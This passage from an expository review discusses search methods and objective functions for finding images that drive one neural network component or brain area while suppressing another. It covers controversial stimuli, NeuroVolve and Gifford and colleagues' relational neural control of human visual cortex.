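| Top dataset examples | A large, varied dataset | Ordinary inputs that activate the component strongly | Inputs missing from the dataset; which of several things that occur together matters | The component responds strongly to these natural inputs |
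| Generated input | Repeated access to the responses, and often gradients or a generator | Unexpected causes, including some missing from the dataset | Causes of weaker responses; inputs outside the search's reach | The component responds this strongly to this input |
| Search along a probe's direction | Labelled examples and a search method | Cues the probe relies on; new inputs that produce a known behaviour | Triggers without known examples | This input raises the probe's score and, if tested, produces the behaviour |

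## Objectives that separate two components

A search improves a single score, so a search on two components needs a rule that combines their responses into one number. Some rules can give a high score to an input that hardly affects one of the components.

The responses also have to be on a common scale. If A's responses to photographs range from 0 to 100 and B's from 0 to 1, the difference between them depends almost entirely on A. The usual remedy is to standardise each component's responses by subtracting their average over a reference set of inputs and dividing by their standard deviation over the same set. A standardised response of 2 is two standard deviations above average. The symbols *a* and *b* denote the standardised responses of A and B.

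### Four targets and three kinds of score

Each component can be high or low, which gives two aligning targets and two separating ones. The table shows three ways to score each target, where *t* is a threshold the experimenter chooses.

| Target | Sum or difference | Threshold on each | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | a + b | a ≥ t and b ≥ t | min(a, b) |
| Both low | −a − b | a ≤ −t and b ≤ −t | min(−a, −b) |
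| A high, B low | a − b | a ≥ t and b ≤ −t | min(a, −b) |
| A low, B high | b − a | a ≤ −t and b ≥ t | min(−a, b) |

The weakness of a plain difference is that a search can raise it by moving only one component. Take three invented images, with A high and B low as the target and a threshold of 1.5:

| Image | a | b | Difference | Passes both thresholds | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
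| 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 | No | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −3.4 | 3.6 | No | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 3.0 | Yes | 1.5 |

Image 1 ranks first by the difference, although B responds to it slightly more than to an average photograph. Image 2 suppresses B but barely affects A. Image 3 ranks last, although it is the only one that does what the experimenter asked for.

Thresholds rule out the first two images, but a simple pass or fail gives a search nothing to climb, because almost every early candidate fails. A capped score solves this:

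min(a, t) + min(−b, t)

The three images now score 1.0, 1.7 and 3.0. Once A reaches 1.5, increasing it further does not raise the score, so the search can improve the score only by lowering B.

Optimizing the worse of the two scores has a similar effect and doesn't need a threshold. But the gradient then depends only on the component that is further behind, so a step that helps that component can undo progress on the other.

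Maximum differentiation competition, an older method for comparing models, changes an image so that one model's response rises or falls while the other's stays fixed. This tests whether one response can change without the other, which is a weaker requirement than moving the two in opposite directions.

### Why separating inputs are rare

Suppose that the standardised responses of A and B follow normal distributions and correlate at 0.9 over ordinary photographs. The standard deviations of their difference and sum are

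SD(a − b) = √(2 − 2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.45

SD(a + b) = √(2 + 2 × 0.9) ≈ 1.95

Many surrogates of the human brain are trained on the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains fMRI responses to 73,000 photographs. The largest of 73,000 random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean. In a random collection of that many photographs, the highest sum would therefore be about 8.4, but the highest difference would be only about 1.9.

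A sum of 8.4 means both components are about 4.2 standard deviations above average, which is extreme for each. A difference of 1.9, if split evenly, means A is only about 1 standard deviation above its average and B about 1 below, which is ordinary for both. The split is often uneven. The difference in this example is independent of the sum, so in about a third of such collections, the photograph with the largest difference would have B above its average or A below its average.

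About 8,400 of the 73,000 photographs would drive both components above 1. But only about one photograph in seven million would drive A above 1 and B below −1, so the collection probably contains none that do.

A larger collection would hardly help, since doubling the best difference to 3.9 would take more than 10¹⁷ random photographs. A search with a generator can keep a change that lowers B slightly and build on it in the next round, so it doesn't need one image to have all the right properties by chance.

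The correlation depends on the photographs as well as the components. The responses of the invented components A and B, which weight curvature and fur differently, correlate at 0.9 if curvature and fur vary equally, but at only about 0.36 in a different set of photographs. A generator that can vary curvature and fur independently isn't limited by that correlation.

But separating two highly correlated components becomes harder the more closely a generator has to follow natural images. The diffusion method EnergyDPS aims to multiply each image's natural probability by e^{βs}, where the score *s* is here the sum or difference of the two responses. If the score is normally distributed, this raises its average by β times its variance. Reaching an average of 3 takes a β of about 0.8 for the sum and 15 for the difference. The resulting collection's divergence from natural images is 1.2 for the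 sum and 22.5 for the difference. Real responses are not exactly normal, so these numbers are only illustrative, but images that strongly separate two highly correlated components are bound to be unusual.

### Controversial stimuli

The best-known separating search compares whole models. Golan and colleagues looked for images that one classifier recognises as, say, a 7 and another as a 3. Their score is the lowest of four numbers:

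c(x) = min{ P_A(7), 1 − P_A(3), P_B(3), 1 − P_B(7) }

P_A(7) is model A's probability that the image contains a 7. All four terms are necessary because the models judged each digit separately, so one model could detect both a 7 and a 3. Suppose A gives 0.95 to the 7 and 0.1 to the 3, while B gives 0.6 to the 3 and 0.2 to the 7. The four terms are then 0.95, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8. The score is the smallest of these, 0.6, and it can rise only if B becomes more confident about the 3.

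The search starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels by gradient ascent. To avoid the drawback of a strict minimum, it climbs a smooth version:

−log Σᵢ e^{−αlᵢ}

The *l*ᵢ are the four corresponding logits, with a minus sign on the two that should be low. The search raises α from 1 to 10 and then to 100, so all four affect the gradient at first, and the lowest one dominates as α grows. If the final score was below 0.85, Golan and colleagues started again from new noise, for up to five attempts.

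They compared nine models of handwritten digits and seven models of small colour photographs in ten categories. Most were ordinary classifiers, which learn only to tell the classes apart, or classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples. A few also modelled what images of each class look like. For example, Analysis by Synthesis has a separate generative network for each digit and classifies an image by how well each network accounts for it.

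In the digit experiment, 30 participants saw 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary digits, and rated how likely it was that each of the ten digits was present. In the photograph experiment, 60 participants rated 420 controversial images and 60 ordinary ones, with each half of the group seeing a different set of controversial images. Each model's score was the correlation between its probabilities and the participants' ratings.

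Analysis by Synthesis predicted the ratings of digits best. The Joint Energy Model, which learns both to classify images and to estimate how probable they are, predicted the ratings of photographs best. No model predicted a participant's ratings as well as the other participants' average ratings did.

Images that separated two ordinary classifiers usually looked meaningless to people, which counts against both classifiers. One of the digit classifiers had been trained on images without digits, but it still detected digits in the meaningless-looking images. When an ordinary classifier was paired with Analysis by Synthesis, the image was almost always a recognisable digit, the one that Analysis by Synthesis had detected.

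Golan and colleagues take the results as evidence that human recognition may include generative elements, but the support for this is mixed. On ordinary digits alone, the ordinary classifiers predicted people's ratings better than Analysis by Synthesis did. On the controversial photographs alone, the Joint Energy Model did not differ significantly from the classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples. The experiments show more convincingly that separating inputs can reveal large differences between models that perform almost equally well on ordinary images.

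### From whole models to internal components

Controversial stimuli separate the final outputs of two models. The same search can target two components inside one network, but several things change.

If one model classifies an image as a 7 and another classifies it as a 3, at least one of them is wrong, and people can say which. But two neurons that respond differently to an image may both be working correctly, so participants can't determine which is right. Finding such an image shows only that the two responses differ, and any conclusion about what the neurons represent needs further argument.

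The responses of internal components also often lack the natural high and low that probabilities have. Suppose a sparse autoencoder feature has a response of 5 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Its average response is 0.05 and its standard deviation is about 0.5, so a response of zero is only 0.1 standard deviations below average. No input can push the response a full standard deviation below average, so the sensible definition of "low" is zero.

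If two such features respond independently, 0.99% of inputs activate the first and not the second, while only 0.01% activate both. Aligning inputs are therefore much rarer than separating ones, which may be one reason Cardoso and colleagues had to search for a prompt that activated both their Marvel feature and their magnet feature. Separating two sparse features is difficult, and probably interesting, only if they usually activate together.

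Searches inside a network could produce meaningless images, as searches on pairs of ordinary classifiers did. A search over pixels could probably separate many pairs of neurons with patterns that look like static. This would show that the neurons respond differently to static, but it might reveal little about how they differ on recognisable images. A generator or a regulariser therefore matters at least as much here as it does in a search that drives a single component.

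### Two face areas in the brain

The occipital face area (OFA) and the fusiform face area (FFA) in the human visual cortex both respond strongly to faces, so photographs distinguish them poorly. BrainDiVE, introduced in *Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration* (2023), uses the gradient of an fMRI surrogate to steer a diffusion model towards images that should drive a chosen area. In that paper, it targeted OFA and FFA separately instead of maximising the difference between their predicted responses. Separate searches could distinguish the areas only if they ended at different images, which did not happen for the invented components A and B.

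Henderson, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative modeling tools for characterizing human higher visual cortex*, measured new volunteers' brain responses to BrainDiVE's images in a scanner and reported that the images could activate the two face areas differentially. *Diffusion-based stimulus optimization reveals functional organization across higher visual cortex* (2026) describes the study more fully. None of the 12 volunteers had supplied data for the surrogate, and the measured category selectivity was significantly greater for the generated images than for natural ones.

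Henderson and colleagues conclude that the two areas represent distinct aspects of faces. This is plausible, but the generated images also exaggerated certain low-level and mid-level image statistics, so it is harder to tell which property of the images caused the difference. Differential activation is also a weaker result than driving one area while suppressing the other, because two areas can respond differently to an image that drives both well above their averages. Such an image would satisfy a difference score but not a pair of thresholds that require one response to be high and the other low.

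### Choosing a pattern across several areas

*Natural scene reconstruction from fMRI signals using generative latent diffusion* describes a way to generate an image for a target pattern of brain activity without a search. The method constructs an artificial fMRI pattern in which one area is active and the others are silent or nearly so, then converts it into an image with a decoder, a model trained to reconstruct images from brain activity. Perhaps no image produces such a pattern in a real brain, but the decoder returns an image regardless.

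*NeuroVolve* searches for the image instead, and can target two areas at once. It starts from a photograph and represents it by 16 vectors of 768 numbers each. A surrogate predicts the brain's responses directly from these vectors, and gradient ascent adjusts them. The diffusion model only has to turn the result into an image, so the gradient never passes through it. To activate one area and suppress another, the method maximises

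½(a − b) − ½|a + b|

where *a* and *b* are now the average predicted responses of the two areas. The second term keeps one area from doing all the work. If *a* + *b* is positive, the expression simplifies to −*b*, and if it is negative, to *a*. In both cases the result is the smaller of *a* and −*b*, so this is exactly the worse-of-the-two score from the table. The version for activating both areas, ½(a + b) − ½|a − b|, likewise equals min(a, b).

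The search covered V1, FFA and the parahippocampal place area (PPA), which responds to scenes. Starting from a picture of a cat, it produced faces in architectural settings when the objective was to drive both FFA and PPA, and faces on a plain background when the objective was to drive FFA and suppress PPA. Driving both V1 and FFA produced crowds of faces with fine, colourful patterns. Driving FFA while suppressing V1 produced fewer faces, flatter textures and less colour.

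All these two-area results are predictions. In the examples shown in detail, a second surrogate not used in the search also predicted changes in the intended directions. But surrogates may be least reliable on synthetic images like these. In work presented at the Vision Sciences Society's *Functional Organization of Visual Pathways 2* (2026), Ruolin Wang and colleagues tested 126 surrogates of FFA, PPA and a body-selective area and found systematic gaps, including a failure to predict responses to synthetic images.

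*NeuroVolve* reports measured responses for only one target, the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion. Six new volunteers saw five sets of 65 images. Three sets were photographs with high, low or near-zero predicted responses. The other two came from searches that started from the near-zero photographs, one to raise the response and one to lower it. The images meant to raise the response drew significantly stronger responses than the starting photographs. Those meant to lower it drew weaker responses on average, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.088). If suppression is generally harder than activation, a search meant to separate two components may often fail to suppress the one it is supposed to.

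The recordings also show that a search with a single target leaves responses in other areas uncontrolled. The generated images drove area V4 more than the corresponding photographs did, whether the search had tried to raise or lower the amygdala's response. *NeuroVolve* suggests bright colours and textures as a possible cause. A search for images that suppress V4 would have to overcome the generator's tendency to produce images that drive it, and a surrogate that failed to predict this effect would overestimate the separation.

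### Sets of inputs that separate populations

When a component is a whole layer or brain area, its response to an image is a vector, so "high" and "low" may have no obvious meaning. One alternative is to compare which images evoke similar responses in each component. A component's representational similarity matrix lists the correlation between its response vectors for every pair of images in a set. The search then looks for a set of images for which the two components' matrices differ.

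For example, suppose that layer A groups images mainly by object and layer B mainly by colour:

| Pair of images | Similarity in A | Similarity in B |
|---|---|---|
| Brown dog, white dog | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Brown dog, brown sofa | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| White dog, brown sofa | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The two columns correlate at −0.5, so this set separates the layers. If the set were two brown dogs and a white sofa, both layers would give 0.9 to the pair of dogs and 0.1 to the other two pairs, and the columns would correlate perfectly. Here the whole set, rather than any single image, separates or aligns the layers.

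Peng, Norman and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing images to map neural networks to the human brain*, applied this idea to 12 layers of InceptionV1 at once. Their search works as follows:

1. It starts with 16 images of random noise and optimises them to drive channels of the network, which makes them colourful and easy to tell apart.
2. It computes a similarity matrix for each of the 12 layers. With 16 images, each matrix has 120 different pairs.
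3. It correlates the matrices of every two layers, squares the correlations and adds them up.
4. It changes the pixels of all 16 images together to reduce this sum, and repeats steps 2 to 4 for 1,800 rounds.

Squaring penalizes negative correlations as much as positive ones, so the search favors matrices that are unrelated rather than opposite. The resulting correlations were close to zero. The average correlation between layers was lower than for any of 5,000 random sets of 16 natural photographs, so here too, no set in a large sample of ordinary inputs separated the layers as well.

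The structure of a feedforward network limits what such a search can achieve, because each later layer computes its responses from those of earlier layers. If two images produce identical responses throughout an early layer, they also produce identical responses in every layer that depends only on it. But a later layer can remove differences present in an earlier one or magnify small ones, so the similarity matrices can still differ substantially.

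Thirty people then saw the 16 images repeatedly in a scanner. For nine of the 12 layers, Peng and colleagues found brain regions whose similarity matrices significantly matched the layer's. The regions for different layers overlapped less than they did with natural photographs (p = 0.0018), which suggests that the images separated stages of processing in the brain as well as in the network. But the regions didn't follow the expected order from early to late visual areas. Peng and colleagues think this may be because the images are abstract and the network relies on texture.

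They also tried a statistical alternative that needs no new images. For each layer, they removed from the brain's similarity matrix everything that the other 11 layers could explain, then tested whether the remaining layer explained what was left. With natural photographs, this reduced the overlap to a level not significantly different from that of the synthesised images, and the regions followed the expected order more closely. However, the regions varied between sets of photographs, and a regression can't separate two layers whose matrices are almost identical on the available photographs.

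### How much work exists inside one artificial network

The experiment by Peng and colleagues, which was meant to map the brain, is the closest published example of a search for inputs that separate components within one artificial network. It separates whole layers but doesn't drive one layer while suppressing another.

Very little published work seems to search for inputs that separate two chosen neurons, channels or sparse autoencoder features. Nguyen and colleagues' elephant experiment came close by maximising a class's probability, but it used output neurons and had no specific neuron to suppress. Cardoso and colleagues searched on pairs of features, but only for aligning inputs. Experiments on the brain have gone further, including one that separated human V1 from V4.

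That is surprising, because access to exact responses and gradients should make such a search easier in an artificial network. An experimenter could pick two channels whose responses correlate at 0.9 on photographs, run all four targets with two generators, and compare the results.

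## Relational neural control in human visual cortex

The most complete search for both separating and aligning images compares areas of the human brain, two at a time. Gifford, Jastrzębowska and colleagues (2025) call this method relational neural control in *In silico discovery of representational relationships across visual cortex*. One version scores each area's average response, and another compares the patterns of response across the two areas. The search ran entirely on surrogate models of the areas. Six new volunteers then viewed some of the images in a scanner.

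The study covers eight areas. V1, V2, V3 and V4 form a sequence from early to intermediate processing. The other four each respond most to one category: the extrastriate body area (EBA) to bodies, FFA to faces, and PPA and the retrosplenial cortex (RSC) to scenes. RSC is also involved in navigation.

### Sixty-four surrogates

Each of the eight volunteers in the Natural Scenes Dataset saw at most 10,000 of its 73,000 photographs, and only 1,000 were common to all eight. To fill the gaps, Gifford and colleagues trained a separate surrogate for each area in each person, 64 in all, on up to 9,000 photographs that only that person had seen. They used the surrogates to predict responses to all 73,000.

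Unlike most surrogates, these learned their visual features from the brain recordings instead of taking them from an existing image network. Each voxel has its own readout that learns which part of the image affects the voxel and which features matter there.

Every surrogate also started from its own random weights. Two surrogates with a common starting point might make the same errors, which would make two areas look more alike than they are. This precaution helps less in the search for images that separate two areas, because errors that the surrogates don't share add to the difference between their predictions, and a search for large differences will pick up some of these errors.

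To measure accuracy, Gifford and colleagues used 515 photographs that every participant had seen three times. They squared the correlation between each voxel's predicted and measured responses, then divided by the highest value that the noise allowed. For example, if a voxel's signal has half the standard deviation of its noise, the highest possible value with three showings is 0.25 / (0.25 + 1/3), or 0.43. A correlation of 0.5 then gives 0.25 / 0.43, so the surrogate explains 58% of the explainable variance. They repeated the test on 284 artificial images, which were very different from the training photographs.

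| Area | New photographs | Artificial images |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 78.1% | 60.7% |
| V2 | 72.5% | 52.2% |
| V3 | 65.1% | 46.8% |
| V4 | 53.3% | 38.9% |

Gifford and colleagues consider these surrogates a solid foundation for experiments. That is fair for V1, but the V4 surrogates fail to predict almost half of the explainable variation in responses to photographs and about three fifths of it for artificial images.

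The predictions have the advantage of containing less noise than recordings. In all eight people, the surrogates predicted the response to a single showing of a photograph better than the average response to two other showings did.

The searches used only voxels whose signal had a standard deviation at least half that of their noise. By the counts in the study's preprint, Gifford, Jastrzębowska and colleagues (2024) kept 42% of the voxels in V1 and 21% of those in V4. For one volunteer, they kept 13 of the 799 voxels in RSC. An area's average response is therefore the average over its most reliable voxels, which may be a small part of the area.

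### Searching on the average response

The simplest version of the method ranks photographs:

1. For each of the 73,000 photographs, it averages the predicted responses of an area's voxels, which gives one number per area.
2. It ranks the photographs by the sum of the two areas' numbers to find aligning images, and by their difference to find separating ones.
3. It keeps 25 photographs from each end of both rankings, one set for each of the four targets, provided that both areas are at least 0.04 from their baselines in the intended direction.

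The baseline is the average response to 25 typical photographs. To find them, Gifford and colleagues drew a million random sets of 25 and chose the one whose average response was closest to the overall mean. The threshold of 0.04 is low, since each voxel's recorded responses are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. It rejects images that shift one area's response in the wrong direction, but accepts images that barely change the response of one of the areas.

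This is not a closed-loop search, because the responses don't determine any further images. Gifford and colleagues chose the images using seven people's surrogates, tested them on the eighth person's, and repeated this with each person left out in turn, which is a good check on whether the result depends on particular people.

The researchers tested significance in each person separately, then calculated how likely that many significant results would be if nobody had the effect. With a 5% false-positive rate, three or more of the eight people would have significant results by chance only about 0.6% of the time. The group result can therefore count as significant when the effect is found in just three people, which shows that it exists in some people but not that it is universal.

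By this standard, most pairs of early areas could be aligned and separated, although their responses to photographs were highly correlated. The separation grew with the number of steps between two areas in the sequence, which ranged from one for V1 and V2 to three for V1 and V4. The correlation between the areas' responses fell with distance in all eight people. Images that suppressed both areas also had less effect when the areas were further apart, but the effect of images that drove both did not decline with distance. Gifford and colleagues suggest that distant areas differ more because they have fewer direct connections, and because later areas take in larger parts of the image and respond to more complex features.

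The results held up when the researchers repeated the search on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet and on 26,107 pictures of single objects, and when they used new surrogates trained on recordings of seven people from another dataset. The new surrogates are the stronger check, since changing the photographs can't correct an error in the original surrogates. But they had the same design as the originals and were trained on little V4 data, with 65 or fewer usable voxels in five of the seven people.

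### From photographs to the simplest image

Gifford and colleagues looked most closely at V1 and V4. Many of the photographs that drove V1 and suppressed V4 showed green vegetation. Those with the opposite effect showed objects on smooth backgrounds, such as a plane in the sky.

V1 might have been responding to the colour green, to plants or to fine texture. In the other image collections, the separating photographs didn't always show vegetation or planes, but they still differed in fine texture and objects. This suggests that texture and objects were the cause, though any photograph contains many other things.

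To remove those other things, Gifford and colleagues generated images that had to control both areas and also be as simple as possible. Their genetic algorithm searched the codes of DeePSiM, the generator used in the early monkey experiments:

1. It starts with 1,000 random codes of 4,096 numbers each, and DeePSiM turns them into images.
2. The surrogates predict the V1 and V4 responses to each image, averaged over all eight people.
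3. Each area has a threshold 0.6 above or below its baseline, depending on the target. If either area falls short, the image's score is the sum or difference of the two responses. If both pass, the score is the size of the image's PNG file, and smaller is better. Every image that passes ranks ahead of every image that doesn't.
4. The best 250 codes survive unchanged. The algorithm makes 750 new ones, each with three quarters of its numbers from the better of two parents and one quarter from the other. Each number then has a one in four chance of a random change.
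5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for 500 rounds.

A run tests 500,000 images. Showing them all to a person once, at the later scanner experiment's pace of four seconds per image, would take 23 days without a break.

File size works as a measure of simplicity because PNG stores plain or repetitive areas in few bytes and irregular detail in many. If a picture of grass with a dog passes both thresholds at 200 kilobytes, and the same grass without the dog also passes at 150, the search selects the second picture. Over many rounds, it tends to remove whatever the responses don't require. A search for the strongest response doesn't favor simpler pictures, so an irrelevant detail like the dog can remain as long as it doesn't weaken the response.

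| Target | Photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| V1 high, V4 low | Fine-textured backgrounds, such as vegetation | An even, fine-textured pattern |
| V4 high, V1 low | One or more objects on a smooth background | Several small object-like shapes on a plain background |
| Both high | Fine detail and objects together, such as cluttered food | Many small object-like shapes packed together |
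| Both low | Empty skies | Plain white |

The simplicity rule favours plain backgrounds whatever the areas respond to, so the plain background in the second row is weak evidence about V1 and V4. The fine texture in the first row is stronger evidence, because it makes the file larger and the search would have removed it if the responses hadn't depended on it. When Gifford and colleagues also ran the search without the simplicity rule, the images were more complex but contained the same main features.

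For each target, all ten runs ended in very similar images. The paper takes this as a sign that these features are the best ones for controlling the two areas. The agreement shows that the search is reliable, but it can't rule out a bias in the generator or the surrogates, because every run used the same ones.

In one run reported in the preprint, the search took 32 rounds to reach the thresholds for suppressing both areas, 35 for driving both, 76 for driving V4 while suppressing V1, and 372 for driving V1 while suppressing V4. A plain white image suppresses V4, so the difficulty in the last case is probably finding a texture that drives V1 strongly without also driving V4. The score may have made this slower, because it is a simple difference until both areas pass their thresholds.

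Neuroscientists already knew from studying each area alone that V1 responds to fine detail and V4 to object-like shapes. The result is mainly evidence that the method works, since the method recovered these preferences without anyone specifying them. The images that drive both areas simply combine the two preferences, which makes it harder to draw conclusions about what the areas share.

### Searching on patterns of response

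Averaging over voxels discards the differences between them. The second version of relational neural control keeps these differences by comparing the two areas' similarity matrices for a batch of 50 photographs. The score is the correlation between the matrices, which should be high for a batch meant to align the areas and near zero for one meant to separate them.

Because the score belongs to the whole batch, Gifford and colleagues used a genetic algorithm instead of a ranking:

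1. It starts with 2,400 random batches of 50 photographs and scores them.
2. It keeps the best 200.
3. It makes five altered copies of each, replacing 1, 5, 12, 25 or 38 of the photographs at random.
4. It adds 1,200 new random batches, which brings the total back to 2,400.
5. It repeats this for 2,000 rounds.

The small replacements refine a good batch, while the large ones and the new random batches keep the search from settling on one batch too early. This version searches only existing photographs and does not generate new images.

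The search found aligning and separating batches for every pair of early areas, with significant results in at least seven of the eight people. Scores for the separating batches fell as the areas got further apart, but scores for the aligning batches didn't, probably because they were already close to the maximum of 1.

Many of the photographs that aligned V1 and V4 had sky in the upper half. These photographs align the two areas because both contain a map of the visual field, so each voxel responds to one part of the image. In an invented area with two voxels for the upper half of the image and two for the lower, a photograph with sky above and objects below might produce the responses (−1, −1, 1, 1), and one with objects above and a plain floor below might produce (1, 1, −1, −1). Two sky photographs correlate at 1, and a sky photograph correlates with the other kind at −1. Any second area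 with the same map gives the same correlations, so the two areas' matrices agree perfectly. This holds whether the voxels respond to texture or to shapes, because plain sky contains neither.

Gifford and colleagues checked this by separating the voxels for the upper and lower parts of the visual field. In both V1 and V4, sky photographs produced lower predicted responses in the upper-field voxels than in the lower-field ones. The aligning photographs without sky produced the opposite pattern.

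They found no common feature in the separating batches, and suggest that several features contribute and none dominates. The correlations in these matrices were weaker, so a less interesting possibility is that the search chose photographs that neither area distinguishes sharply. Small errors in the surrogates would then be enough to make the two matrices unrelated.

### Areas with preferred categories

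The method also worked on the four later areas. EBA and FFA both prefer living things, while PPA and RSC both prefer scenes. Gifford and colleagues expected areas with similar preferences to be easier to align and harder to separate, and both versions of the search confirmed this. Average responses to photographs correlated strongly within each group and negatively between the groups.

Negatively correlated areas are easy to separate. For example, an ordinary portrait will probably drive FFA and suppress PPA without any search. The search also separated areas with similar preferences, such as PPA and RSC, which is more informative, but the RSC result warrants caution because some people had few usable RSC voxels.

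Gifford and colleagues then placed all eight areas on a flat map, with areas closer together if they responded more similarly. For the full set of photographs, the map had three properties:

- The distances between early areas matched their order in the sequence.
- The later areas grouped by preferred category.
- The early areas were closer to each other than to the later ones.

The images from the searches broke one or two of these properties, but never all three. For example, photographs that suppressed V1 and drove V2 put V1 closer to V3 than to V2 on the map. The researchers interpret this as the network varying around a typical arrangement. Part of the effect is due to selection, since photographs chosen to separate V1 from V2 are bound to move them apart.

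### The test in the scanner

Six people who had not contributed data to the surrogates saw the V1 and V4 images. The first session used 150 photographs from the search on average responses: 25 for each of the four targets and 25 baseline photographs for each area. Each appeared six times, for two seconds each time. The second session used 150 photographs from the search on patterns, of which 50 were aligning, 50 separating and 50 baseline. Each appeared eight times. To keep their attention on the screen, the volunteers pressed a button whenever the cartoon character Buzz Lightyear appeared.

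Each of the four targets involves two areas, so the first session produced eight comparisons with the baseline. Seven came out as predicted, in at least four of the six people. The exception was in the condition meant to drive V4 and suppress V1, where the photographs suppressed V1 but did not significantly drive V4.

The experiment confirmed that photographs can drive V1 while suppressing V4, but driving V4 while suppressing V1 remains a prediction. In the amygdala test with *NeuroVolve*, suppression was the part that did not reach significance, so neither driving nor suppression is reliably easier to achieve.

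Gifford and colleagues don't explain the failure, but there are several plausible reasons. The V4 surrogates were the least accurate of the early ones. The low threshold of 0.04 may have admitted photographs that ranked highly mostly because they suppressed V1. Adjusting every photograph to the same average brightness may also have changed some responses. *Publisher Correction* (Gifford, Jastrzębowska and colleagues, 2025) fixed a graph of these results in which the data points had appeared too low.

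In the second session, the aligning batch raised the agreement between the V1 and V4 matrices above the baseline, and the separating batch lowered it. The aligning result is more convincing because scanner noise lowers the correlation between matrices, most of all for photographs that produce only weak differences in pattern. If the separating photographs produced such weak differences, noise could account for part of their low score.

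An earlier conference abstract, *Disentangling the unique contribution of human retinotopic regions using neural control* (Gifford and Cichy, 2024), reports that the V1 and V4 images also separated EEG responses over time. This is supporting evidence at best, because an EEG electrode can't show which area responded.

Participants in the scanner saw only photographs selected from the dataset, not the generated images. The evidence that fine texture and object-like shapes are enough by themselves to separate V1 from V4 therefore comes entirely from surrogates, which are less accurate on artificial images and can fail on optimised ones. A direct test would need only 40 images, ten for each target, far fewer than the 150 in either session.

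### How the search would run on two layers of an artificial network

*Relational Neural Control* (Gifford, Jastrzebowska and colleagues, 2024), a short early paper on the method, lists AI models among the systems it could be used on. Gifford and Cichy likewise say it can separate representations in artificial systems. No published study seems to have tried the method on two layers of one network, so the following procedure is an illustration.

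Suppose a researcher wants to compare an early and a late layer of an image classifier.

| Step | In the brain study | In the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | Surrogates predict them | The network gives them exactly |
| Common scale | Standardise each voxel | Standardise each channel over a set of photographs |
| Average-level search | Rank 73,000 photographs by sum or difference | The same, with a threshold for each layer |
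| Generated images | Pass both thresholds, then reduce the file size | The same, with at least two generators |
| Pattern-level search | Compare similarity matrices for batches of 50 photographs | The same, using each layer's response vectors |
| Held-out test | Surrogates of a person left out of the selection | A copy of the network trained from another random start |
| Final test | Show selected photographs to new people | Measure the exact responses to every image, including the generated ones |

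The last row lists the largest advantage. The researcher could immediately check whether a generated image drives one layer and suppresses the other, which the brain study did not test.

The held-out test depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know how early and late layers differ in general could train eight copies of the network, choose images using seven and test them on the eighth. An auditor who cares about one particular network wouldn't need the copies, because the audit may be looking for quirks of that network.

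A layer's average response could be hard to interpret. If its channels respond to hundreds of unrelated things, the average may mostly reflect how much detail or contrast the image contains. The average-level search would probably work better on a group of channels that respond to similar features, such as the curve detectors in InceptionV1. The pattern-level search is the more natural choice for whole layers.

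The sky result also suggests a control for that search. Layers in an image network often preserve the positions of things in the picture, so two layers could produce matching similarity matrices only because both respond to an empty upper half. The researcher could run the search once on the full responses and once after averaging each channel over all positions. If an aligning batch keeps its high score after the averaging, the agreement between the layers doesn't depend on where things are in the image.

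## What separated responses show about shared and unique content

Gifford and colleagues chose images that align or separate the responses of two brain areas. They assumed that aligned responses indicate content the areas share, and that separated responses indicate content only one area has. They note that this assumption "is not a given". An example with three numbers shows when it holds and when it fails.

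### A linear example

Suppose that an input consists of three numbers, *s*, *p* and *q*, which can be positive or negative, and that two components respond as follows:

A = s + p,  B = s + q

Here *s* is shared content, *p* is content unique to A, and *q* is content unique to B. The input has length 1 (*s*² + *p*² + *q*² = 1), because otherwise a search could increase both responses without limit.

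A search to separate the two maximises A − B, which equals *p* − *q* because the shared feature cancels out. The best input is (0, 1, −1)/√2, which gives A a response of 0.71 and B a response of −0.71. This input contains only the unique parts, so the assumption is right here.

A search for inputs that drive both components maximises A + B, which equals 2*s* + *p* + *q*. The best input is (2, 1, 1)/√6, and both components respond to it with 1.22. The purely shared input, (1, 0, 0), gives each only 1, so including both unique features raises both responses. Deleting *p* and *q* from the best input lowers each response to 0.82, so a third of each response came from unique content. Maximising the smaller response instead of the sum gives the same input, because the two responses are already equal there.

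An aligning search can succeed even when A and B share nothing. If A = *p* and B = *q*, the input (0, 1, 1)/√2 drives both to 0.71, which is 71% of each one's maximum.

Likewise, the images that drove both V1 and V4 contained the two features that had separated the areas, fine texture and object-like shapes. Gifford and colleagues argue that if the assumption had held, these images would have shown features that don't separate the areas. They conclude that it failed for aligning images chosen by average response, and suggest that this may be why driving both areas worked as well for distant areas as for neighbouring ones. The example fits that suggestion. If each component can reach at most 1, the best joint response is 1 when the components are identical and only falls to 0.71 when they have nothing in common. But driving and suppressing are symmetric in the example, so it can't explain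 why suppressing both areas did get harder with distance.

Gifford and colleagues think the assumption is correct for the separating images chosen by average response and for both kinds of batch chosen by response pattern. The claim is hard to check for the batches with separated patterns because nobody could identify a feature those photographs shared.

### Separated responses without unique content

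In the example, *s* did not affect the separating input because it had the same weight in both components. The two invented components that respond to curvature and fur give those features different weights. Both respond to curvature, yet the search that separated them ended at a smooth round shape. A separating input may therefore show only that one component gives a feature more weight than the other does.

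Two components can even come apart when they hold exactly the same information. Let B = tanh(A), where tanh is a function that rises steeply around zero and levels off near 1. When A is 1, B is 0.76, and the difference is 0.24. When A is 5, B is 0.9999, and the difference is 4. A search on the difference would look like a success, but anyone who knows B exactly can calculate A, and the reverse. (In a brain, a little noise would make it impossible to tell a B of 0.9999 from a B of 0.99, so B really would carry less.)

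Finding an input that makes A high and B low rules out the case where B rises whenever A does, but not B = −A, where each response also determines the other. If two responses change continuously with the input and each determines the other, B either always rises with A or always falls as A rises. No search can then reach both separating targets (one response high, the other low) if B rises, or both aligning targets (both high or both low) if B falls. A pair of components that reaches all four targets therefore can't hold the same information. In the scanner, V1 and V4 reached only three.

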